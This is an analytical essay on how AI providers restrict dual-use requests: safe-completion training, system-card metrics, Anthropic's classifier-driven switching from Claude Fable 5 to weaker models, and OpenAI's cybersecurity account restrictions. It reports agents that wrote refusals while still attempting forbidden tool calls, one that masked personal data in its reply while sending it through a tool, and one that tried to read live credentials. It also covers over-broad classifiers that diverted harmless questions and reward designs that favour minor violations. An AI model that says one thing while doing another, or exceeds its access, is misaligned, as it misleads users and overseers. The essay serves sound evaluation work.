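GPT-5's reply withheld the values and explained why. It referred the user to fire-safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and certified firing systems, whose manuals give the relevant limits. It also offered to write a checklist of questions for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. A licensed technician could finish the job using these resources. An attacker could look for the same data sheets, but the model would not have done the design work.

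Yuan and colleagues present this as a safe completion, although GPT-5 gave none of the figures the user had asked for and its own reasoning described the reply as a polite refusal. It can be hard to tell a partial answer from a considerate refusal. The overview of car theft is more clearly a partial answer, because it contains some of what the user wanted. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative approach, in which the model still refuses the same requests but its refusals are more explanatory and constructive.

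Some invented scores for the pyrotechnics question show how the reward favours one reply over another.

| Reply | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| General guidance without values | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| General guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The full answer gets no reward and the bare refusal almost none, so training pushes the model towards general guidance. But the reply that breaks the policy slightly gets the highest reward. If extra detail raises helpfulness from *h*₁ to *h*₂ and lowers safety from 1 to *s*, the reward rises whenever *s* is greater than *h*₁/*h*₂, which is 0.75 in this example. Yuan and colleagues aim for strict adherence to the policy, but their formula strongly discourages severe violations while leaving some incentive for minor ones.

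### Results by apparent intent

For a controlled comparison, the researchers trained two models that resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. They then compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so GPT-5 Thinking's better results cannot be attributed to safety training alone.

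The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, based only on their text. Automated graders then marked each reply as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe replies, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
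|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 percentage points higher |

The controlled comparison supports the main claim because the new training made replies safer on dual-use prompts, where the old method was weakest. Helpfulness scores also rose sharply on malicious prompts, but more informative refusals could have raised the average without the model assisting with malicious plans. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and concrete alternatives score 3.

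Safety fell slightly in one part of the controlled test, on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably of low severity, as the reward formula would lead one to expect. When they graded the unsafe replies by potential harm, those produced after the new training tended to be less harmful for all three kinds of prompt.

In a separate test of 620 biology prompts, 42.7% of the replies from o3 that graders marked as unsafe could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. In the controlled pair, the new training left safety on these prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

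Most of these grades came from OpenAI's own models applying OpenAI's own policy, so the human evaluation is an important check. Three to five reviewers compared the models' replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They did not know which model wrote which reply, and they judged safety for themselves.

| Comparison | Replies judged safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: new training / old training | 90% / 87% | 53% / 30% |
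| GPT-5 Thinking / o3 | 90% / 85% | 56% / 32% |

Ties account for the rest of the last column. These reviewers saw a much larger gain in helpfulness than in safety. They still judged about one in ten replies from the newly trained models to be unsafe or borderline unsafe, although the prompts were far riskier than ordinary traffic.

### What the 2026 model cards report

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credited safe-completion training with better handling of illicit requests in the faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 as well. The card's main measure was the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies.

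OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the same measure but sorts the results by subject instead of by the user's apparent intent. The table gives percentage scores for three generations of reasoning models on conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly. Sol is the largest GPT-5.6 model.

| Subject | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.5 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
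| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 99.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Gore | 80.0 | 80.0 | 70.8 |

OpenAI concludes that the GPT-5.6 models perform about as well as their predecessors on everything except gore. Scores in the two illicit categories, where most dual-use questions belong, have not improved since GPT-5.1, though they were already high. The measure also excludes helpfulness, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

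Violations are much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each. OpenAI estimated that about 9 in every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy and about 70 would violate the sexual content policy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its main measure for the company's newest model the "safe completion rate" and applies it to the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI reports that Astra equalled or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations while refusing fewer harmless requests and adding fewer needless caveats. Safety and helpfulness can apparently still improve together, as they did in 2025. OpenAI ran these tests itself. They compare whole models, so they do not isolate the effect of safe-completion training.

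### Does intent still matter?

Yuan and colleagues say their method centres on the safety of the output "rather than a binary classification of the user's intent". A provider can examine a reply but can only guess why the user asked for it. A reply with no usable instructions for a weapon gives an attacker little help, however cleverly they disguised the request.

Deciding which details to withhold still requires an assumption about who is asking. Let *p* be the share of people sending a given request who would misuse a full answer, *B* the benefit to each honest user and *H* the harm done by each dishonest one. A full answer does more good than harm on average only if

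*(1 − p)B > pH*

The older method in effect tried to estimate *p* for the individual user from wording that the user controls. An output rule can use a single value for everyone who might plausibly ask. If one person in 1,000 would misuse the answer, the provider should withhold it when the harm is more than 999 times the benefit. Almost any realistic *p* would lead the provider to withhold a recipe for a biological weapon and to give one for bread. Questions like the earlier one about attacks on a web server fall between these extremes. An output rule must give the defender and the attacker the same reply unless it also considers who is asking.

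Under OpenAI's rules, the model must refuse a user who states a clear intent to cause harm, such as wanting to blow up a building, even when the policy would let anyone else have the information. The graders score each reply together with its prompt, so the same text can earn different rewards for different prompts.

Later models rely on inferred intent in more ways. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more strictly, and on more dual-use subjects, when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. It also tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the model has to infer the danger from the whole conversation because no single message reveals it. Judging outputs has still reduced how often a guess about intent decides the reply, and made a wrong guess less harmful. If the model mistakes an attacker for a student, the attacker gets general guidance instead of instructions.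 The drawback is that an honest expert gets the same general guidance.

### Harmless parts, assembled

A user can try to collect a forbidden answer in pieces. Someone planning to steal a car might ask for an overview of common methods in one conversation, pose as a locksmith in a second to ask how a type of key works, and pose as a locked-out owner in a third. Each reply might be acceptable by itself. Safe-completion training could make this easier than blanket refusals did, because the model now gives general information in cases where it used to refuse entirely.

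Yuan and colleagues do not answer this objection. They discuss attackers who begin with a legitimate-looking pretext and then push for specifics, and they expect the penalty on actionable detail to help against this tactic. But their graders score one final reply at a time, together with its prompt, so the reward does not measure what a user has accumulated over several conversations.

OpenAI responds with safeguards outside the model. The GPT-5.6 card describes automated systems that search for unsafe patterns "across conversations that would not be clear from any single moment". OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so an attacker who gets past one safeguard may still fail at the next. For Astra, OpenAI describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations.

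These measures address the problem, but they rely on monitoring users, so they again depend on inferring intent. The car thief's three questions could also come from a novelist or a locksmith. The measures also have less evidence to use if the thief spreads the questions over several accounts or asks another company's model. The objection is weaker for the most dangerous subjects, where general knowledge is easy to find and the hard part is the practical detail that the model withholds.

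### When the refusal is only text

In an ordinary chat, a model's only output is text, so refusing a request is enough to withhold what the user asked for. Companies increasingly use models as agents, which also call tools, for example to query a database or export a file. An agent can write a refusal and still make a forbidden tool call.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. In February 2026 they tested six models as assistants in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure management. Each assistant had four or five simulated tools that returned invented records containing personal information. In seven scenarios per field, a user tried to obtain restricted data, for example by claiming to be a senior official, inventing an emergency or simply asking. In two control scenarios per field, the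 user requested permitted data.

The researchers ran every scenario under three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced prompt also told it to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and to refuse and explain why if it was not. The third prompt encouraged the model to call tools first and use all of them. With different phrasings, repetitions and levels of monitoring, the experiment produced 17,420 usable results, of which 13,533 involved a forbidden request.

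Software checked each tool call against fixed rules. A run counted as a gap if the model attempted a forbidden call but its final message contained a refusal and none of the planted personal information. The table covers only the forbidden requests. Each cell gives percentages under the neutral, safety-reinforced and tool-encouraging prompts, in that order.

| Model | No forbidden call attempted | Refused in text but attempted a forbidden call |
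|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 / 95 / 74 | 2 / 1 / 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 / 73 / 16 | 21 / 7 / 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 / 57 / 24 | 4 / 5 / 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 / 38 / 50 | 4 / 7 / 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 / 64 / 25 | 8 / 6 / 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 / 60 / 15 | 7 / 4 / 8 |

Under the safety-reinforced prompt, the models refused in text but still attempted a forbidden call in 219 runs, or about 5% of the total. All six models did this at least once. They made one forbidden call in 167 of those runs and two in the other 52. Of the 219 runs, 108 were in legal scenarios. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that talk of privilege and confidentiality reliably prompts a model to write a refusal without stopping its tool calls.

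A low rate in the last column can mean that a model seldom refused. The share of written refusals accompanied by a forbidden call is more informative, because it shows how often a model refused in text but did not stop. GPT-5.2 did worst under the tool-encouraging prompt, where 211 of its 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call. Under the safety-reinforced prompt, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

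Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. The researchers scored the last message, which the model wrote after all its tool calls. A model may therefore have fetched a record, recognised it as confidential and declined to pass it on. That is still a violation, because a real query would already have reached the database, but it is better than disclosing the record. The tools were also simulated and lacked the access checks a real company would probably have. The fixed rules flagged 3.8% of permitted requests as forbidden, rising to 14.2% for DeepSeek.

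Claude's lead is hard to interpret because it made no tool calls in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt, and so could not misuse its tools in those runs. When runs without tool calls are excluded, each model avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of the remaining runs, and Cartagena and Teixeira infer that the models' safety reasoning is similarly limited once they engage with tools. But calling no tools is often the right response to a forbidden request, so excluding those runs also removes many of the best refusals. The adjusted figures probably understate the differences between the models as much as the original figures exaggerate them.

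The researchers suggest that models generate text and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the text. They present this as a hypothesis because they observed only behaviour. For example, GPT-5.2 replaced personal details with "[REDACTED]" in its message while sending the real details through a tool. The reward that Yuan and colleagues describe would not have discouraged this, because it depends only on the prompt and the final reply. A model could make a harmful tool call, then refuse in its reply, and still receive the maximum safety score.

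The template that Loba and colleagues adapted for trucks also did not cover acting on a domain exit. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude identified a request as an attempt at manipulation and decided not to bypass any security measures. It then tried to read four sets of live credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission, and the controls did stop it.

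The experiment included those controls in a third of the runs, using separate software to block forbidden calls and remove personal information from the tools' output. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as without the controls, but under the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a model made such a call and revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. Blocking an agent's forbidden calls is more dependable than relying on the model to refuse, because the block works whatever the model writes.

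OpenAI has begun to grade what a model does with its tools as well as its final reply. The Astra card includes a set of these "agentic safe completion" evaluations, and OpenAI reports that Astra avoids harmful actions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A model that makes a forbidden tool call and then apologises for being unable to help should fail such a test.

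## Claude Fable 5 and the switch to a weaker model

A partial answer still comes from the model the user chose, but when a request to one of Anthropic's most capable public Claude models is flagged, a weaker model answers it. This switch is the closest counterpart in language models to a vehicle's degraded mode, such as limp-home mode.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic considered the model skilled enough at cybersecurity and biology to help someone cause serious damage, so it gave Fable 5 safety classifiers that diverted flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time.

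### How the switch works

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains the process for users of Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Classifiers check every request for four subjects:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware
- dual-use biology, such as virology or drug design
- a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier models, the most advanced language models
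- distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one

The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Someone who asks for a summary of a long report can therefore trigger a switch because of a passage they haven't read.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the two stages of the cybersecurity check. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

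When a classifier flags a request, Claude reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again, just as automated lane keeping stays off until a person acts. The flagged text remains in the conversation and may trigger another switch, so Anthropic suggests editing it before returning to Fable.

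Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and users can reword the request or send it to a weaker model themselves. Opus has its own classifiers, so a request may fail there too.

Two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, also have their own switches, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The table shows what happens to a flagged request on each model.

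| Subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model answers | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

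Anthropic does not explain why Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract their reasoning instead of switching to a weaker model. One plausible reason is that a weaker model's reasoning is also worth copying, so switching would still give the user some of what they wanted.

Developers can also reach Fable through an API, which lets their own software send requests. A flagged API request returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell developers to specify the fallback in every request, because there is no account-wide setting. A retry button that builds its own request can easily omit it. If Opus is overloaded, the developer still gets the refusal, so this fallback needs spare capacity, just as a robotaxi fleet needs available remote assistants.

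A classifier can also interrupt an answer that is already appearing on the screen. Opus then continues from where Fable stopped, and the user keeps the text Fable had already written. Late detection is therefore a problem, as it is when an automated car detects road works too late.

When several agents work on one task, only the agent whose request was flagged moves to Opus. Each response sent to the developer's software includes the name of the model that produced it, and a usage record lists every model involved. People using the developer's product may not learn of the switch unless the developer tells them.

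### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers flag requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers are less likely to miss a harmful one.

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. With a narrow margin, its classifier flags 9 of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones. With a wide margin, it flags all 10 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones. The wide margin catches one more harmful request but also flags 350 more harmless ones. The provider can accept a wider margin more readily if its fallback is a model switch, because Opus would still answer those 350 requests, which a refusal would leave unanswered.

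For Fable 5, Anthropic set the margin much wider than at any earlier launch, partly because the model was more dangerous in the wrong hands and partly because the company wanted to release it soon. More precise classifiers would have taken time to develop, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocking almost all of biology let people in other fields use the model in the meantime. A wide margin also helps against users who try to trick the classifiers, because a minor success usually gets them only material that was probably harmless.

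The margin is hard to narrow because the classifier has to judge work by its description, which may be identical for legitimate and malicious users. In biology, for example, legitimate research can look dangerous. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Anthropic argues that sophisticated malicious users know this and present dangerous work as ordinary research.

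### Hidden weakening and its reversal

Fable 5 at first had a safeguard for requests about developing frontier models that users could not see. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

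The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the purpose was to avoid helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the classifiers were meant to stop the customers most willing to break those terms.

Several critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even frustrating ones, but called the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered the aim legitimate and the concealment a serious mistake. According to WinBuzzer, the policy writer Dean W. Ball warned that the safeguard could silently damage "all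 sorts of work", including his own.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if the aim was to slow AI development, the leading company should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it (Fortune, 2026). His proposal would test whether Anthropic was concerned about the overall pace of development or about its competitors. Mowshowitz allows that it may have been both.

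Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days of the launch. It apologised in a statement to Fortune (2026), saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June it announced that flagged requests on this subject would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. It warned that users might see more false positives as a result.

The critics were right to object to the secrecy. Without a notice, a user may take a deliberately weakened answer for Fable's best advice and spend weeks building on it, when they could have reworded the request, tried another company's model or checked the answer more carefully. Secrecy also hides false positives from Anthropic, because people can't report a wrongful intervention they don't know about. The small share of traffic affected does little to reassure users, since nobody outside Anthropic could have told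 whether their own work was included.

### Four changes in three months

On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, regardless of what they were asking. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which it acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

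Anthropic updated the biology safeguards in August. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in more detail, and consulted experts on the changes. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. In Anthropic's own tests, the update cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

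Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The permission excludes compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers are more likely than defenders to have only the binary.

The next table follows four legitimate requests through these changes and shows which model would usually answer.

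| Request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after the August update | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a blood test result | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| Design a molecule for a new medicine | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Find vulnerabilities in one's own source code | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
| Find vulnerabilities in a compiled program | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |

### What Anthropic's figures leave out

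Anthropic measured all these improvements itself. Its best-known figure, based on early data, is that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the remaining sessions include justified blocks, so 5% is an upper limit on total disruption, not a false positive rate.

An average over all users also hides how much the switch rate varies between them. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or computer security and every one of them triggered a switch, Anthropic could truthfully report that 96% of sessions were unaffected, even though people working in those fields would never get a complete session with Fable 5.

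Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it called the figure a reduction in all biology-related switches. In September, it said the same update made the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second claim is narrower and does not show how often a professional biologist is switched to the weaker model.

Anthropic also applies the 60% reduction both to false positives and to all cybersecurity interventions in an average session of Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes it as a reduction that "some users could see".

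Part of the improvement comes from the change in the rules. Suppose Fable 5 produced 100 false positives, 40 of them on searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Permitting those searches would remove 40 without making the classifier better at telling attackers from defenders. The 60% reduction would remove 60 in total, so better detection would account for only 20. Anthropic has not published the actual split. Extending a system's permitted domain can be a good decision, but it does not make the system monitor the boundary more accurately.

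Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5's "previous safeguards", which since July had flagged more ordinary coding than they did at launch. Some of the reduction may therefore have undone the July increase, although Anthropic also expects significantly fewer false positives than at launch. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

A provider can reduce false positives by flagging less, so these figures need to be read alongside the share of harmful requests that the classifiers miss. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has disclosed that Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the top of the scale on its own set of harmful examples, meaning they missed practically none. For biology, Anthropic gave no rate in its August announcement, saying only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

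None of the announcements reports how many harmful requests get through in real use. That number would be hard to obtain, because the classifiers treat the harmful requests they miss the same way as harmless ones. Even the tests on harmless work depend on a judgement about purpose. To measure how often Fable 5.1 blocks defensive coding, Anthropic sampled past sessions and used a language model to identify the purely defensive ones. Those could have included sessions in which a skilled attacker described the work as defence.

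### The measured cost of switching

Independent testers had trouble measuring Fable 5 because they could not always tell which model had answered. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to tell the two models' answers apart. *The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their results in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published while Fable 5 was suspended in June.

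The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. In one, Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable refused. In the other, every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, a range of economically useful tasks | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5's result on the Vals Index changed little, so the classifiers hardly affected most of that work. But on GPQA Diamond, the model fell from second place to 94th. Vals AI also reported that it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

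The drop of almost 38 points on GPQA Diamond shows the effect of refusing the diverted questions, which is what an API customer without a fallback would experience. When Opus 4.8 answered them instead, the combined score was 93.18%, so Fable 5 could have scored at most 6.8 points higher by answering them all correctly. For science questions of this kind, the result strongly supports Anthropic's claim that an answer from Opus is much better than a refusal.

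However, switching models does more harm on long tasks than on exam questions with short answers. Agents' Last Exam tests whether AI agents can complete long tasks with verifiable results. Its evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often after flagging a science question as cybersecurity or biology, and that Opus 4.8 took over partway through.

| Model and tasks | Pass rate |
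|---|---|
| Fable 5, tasks it completed itself | 22.8% |
| Fable 5, tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| Fable 5, both kinds combined | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8, used on its own | 15.8% |

The seven-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 working alone is probably a better guide to what a diverted user loses than the 5.2-point gap between the first two rows, because the diverted tasks were different and may have been harder. The figures are also not fully consistent. A combined rate of 22.0% would imply that about 15% of tasks were diverted, rather than 35%, so the evaluators may have left some refused tasks out of the combined score.

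In Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two share the same underlying model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the difference of about five points. That difference is an average over the whole test, and scores must have dropped much more on the tasks that triggered a switch than on the rest.

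Other evaluators found smaller effects or could not measure them. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combination of ten tests, recorded a switch on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, and still placed Fable 5 first. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. *The Batch* concludes that testers should report what users receive as well as what a model can do at its best. Such reports would also need to include the test date, since Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

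### Who bears the cost

People whose legitimate work depends on the restricted skills lose the most. A drug designer who pays for Fable 5 gets Opus 5 for the hardest part of the job, and more specialised questions are more likely to trigger a switch. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

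In June, Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier blocked before Fable had written anything. By September, it was charging for such requests when they concerned biology, distillation or frontier model development, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. It charges separately for the Opus answer, with a credit for part of the cost of moving the conversation. A biologist whose harmless request was flagged may therefore pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

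Anthropic defends its safeguards by arguing that a false positive only leaves someone with a worse answer, while a single success by someone developing a biological weapon could be catastrophic. The company also argues that broad safeguards let most people use the model sooner, and it offers less restricted versions to vetted professionals.

That defence is strong for the most dangerous parts of biology. It was much weaker for the questions about blood tests and symptoms that Fable 5 also diverted at launch, because almost nobody asking them could have caused a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledged that the original biology safeguards were overly broad, and its August update removed most of those switches within two months. The delay was tolerable mainly because patients still got answers from a capable model.

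### When the weaker model is a safe place to land

A degraded mode is safe only if the system poses no unreasonable risk while operating in it. A car limited to 30 km/h may be reasonable for reaching a garage on city streets, but it may be a hazard on a motorway. Similarly, the safety of a model switch depends on what the weaker model can still do with the request that triggered the switch.

If the weaker model lacks the dangerous skill, the switch protects against misuse even when the classifier's guess about intent is right. Anthropic makes this case for biology, saying that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. If the weaker model has the same skill, switching only changes which model gives the harmful answer. All of Anthropic's recent frontier models also have classifiers that block a narrow set of questions related to chemical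 and biological weapons, so Anthropic does not rely on the switch for the worst requests.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, because the classifiers triggered consistently across its tests of hacking ability. It concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.8 was already available, this supports the claim that releasing Fable 5.1 added little risk. The comparison doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 is itself safe enough, which depends on that model's abilities and its own safeguards.

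A weaker model can also behave worse. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations of Fable 5.1 with switching enabled and found that conduct was slightly worse on several measures, because the model that took over was less well aligned with the behaviour Anthropic wants. The company considers this acceptable because the replacement is also less able to help with anything harmful. That reasoning probably holds for a request for hacking advice, but it is less reassuring for an agent with access to someone's files, which can do damage through carelessness even without expert skill.

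How much honest users lose in the switch to Opus depends on the task. Opus can explain a blood test about as well as most people need, so a patient loses little. But it lacks the ability a researcher needs to design a molecule, and a plausible but mistaken design could waste more time than a refusal. The notice of the switch is important here because it gives the researcher reason to treat the answer with more caution.

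The weaker model can be about as capable overall as the one it replaces. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, in *The Batch*, reports that Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5 at 61 and Fable 5 at 60, and that Opus 5 cost less per task. A Fable 5 user whose biology question goes to Opus 5 may therefore get an equally good answer, unless the answer depends on the specialised skills that Anthropic wants to withhold. This is close to ideal, because the replacement model should differ from the original only in the ability that makes the request dangerous.

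That ideal becomes harder to maintain as the fallback models improve. Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, but Opus 5.5 is capable enough in biology to need its own switch. For cybersecurity, even flagged requests to Opus 5 go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore has to either keep an older model running for these requests or build a new one that is deliberately poor at hacking but good at everything else.

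## Verified access and account restrictions for cybersecurity requests

After Fable 5 passes a request to a weaker model, the user can select Fable again and continue. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards can affect users for longer, because OpenAI also counts the flags on each account. A user with enough flags can lose all access to a model, even for ordinary programming, and may have to prove their identity to get it back.

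OpenAI introduced these safeguards on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming agent, Codex. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. A model at that level could, for instance, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out.

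### From a flagged request to a restricted account

A fast classifier picks out prompts and replies related to cybersecurity, and a second model sorts them by risk. OpenAI helps fully with low-risk work, limits high-risk dual-use work such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning, and forbids harmful actions such as stealing credentials from someone else's system.

The next step depends on the product and the account's record. The table draws on the system card, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which describes the original rules for Codex, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the API.

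| Fallback | Trigger | What the user is told | Duration | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 answers instead (Codex) | Monitors detect suspicious activity | A notice in Codex, and the model's name in API logs | Not stated | The user verifies their identity |
| Access to the model revoked (API) | Activity passes an unpublished threshold | An error with the code "cyber_policy" | Seven days | It expires, or support lifts it early |
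| Account suspended or banned | Cases of higher concern | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

At launch, the switch to GPT-5.2 applied to accounts rather than single requests, so a user could stay on the weaker model after the suspicious work ended. OpenAI planned to move to request-level checks in most cases because it recognised that verification would not suit everyone. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed the notice, and OpenAI promised to add it to other versions within days.

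OpenAI has agreed not to store some API customers' data. For these customers, it can also block individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer, presumably because it has less stored material to review afterwards.

An attacker switched from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 may not have lost much ability. In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 10 of the 11 attack scenarios that both models attempted, and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 completed 7. But in tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 100% of attempts at simulated network attacks, against 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex, and it also did better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular ran the two models in different software, so the comparison is rough.

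### Why the count matters

OpenAI tuned its monitor to catch as much dangerous material as possible, at the cost of many false positives. It tested the second model on difficult examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled:

| Material checked | High-risk or harmful items caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's replies | 88.8% | 24.1% |

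If such a test contained 100 dangerous replies, the monitor would catch about 89 and wrongly flag about 280 other replies. Ordinary traffic contains easier cases but far fewer dangerous replies, so these figures do not measure how often flags on ordinary users are wrong.

Because the flags are this unreliable, a single flag is weak evidence against anyone. A series of flags is stronger evidence only if the errors are independent. A malware analyst who does the same legitimate work every day will trigger the same false positive every day and look more suspicious as the flags accumulate. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor will flag valuable work and gives this as its reason for launching a verification programme on the same day.

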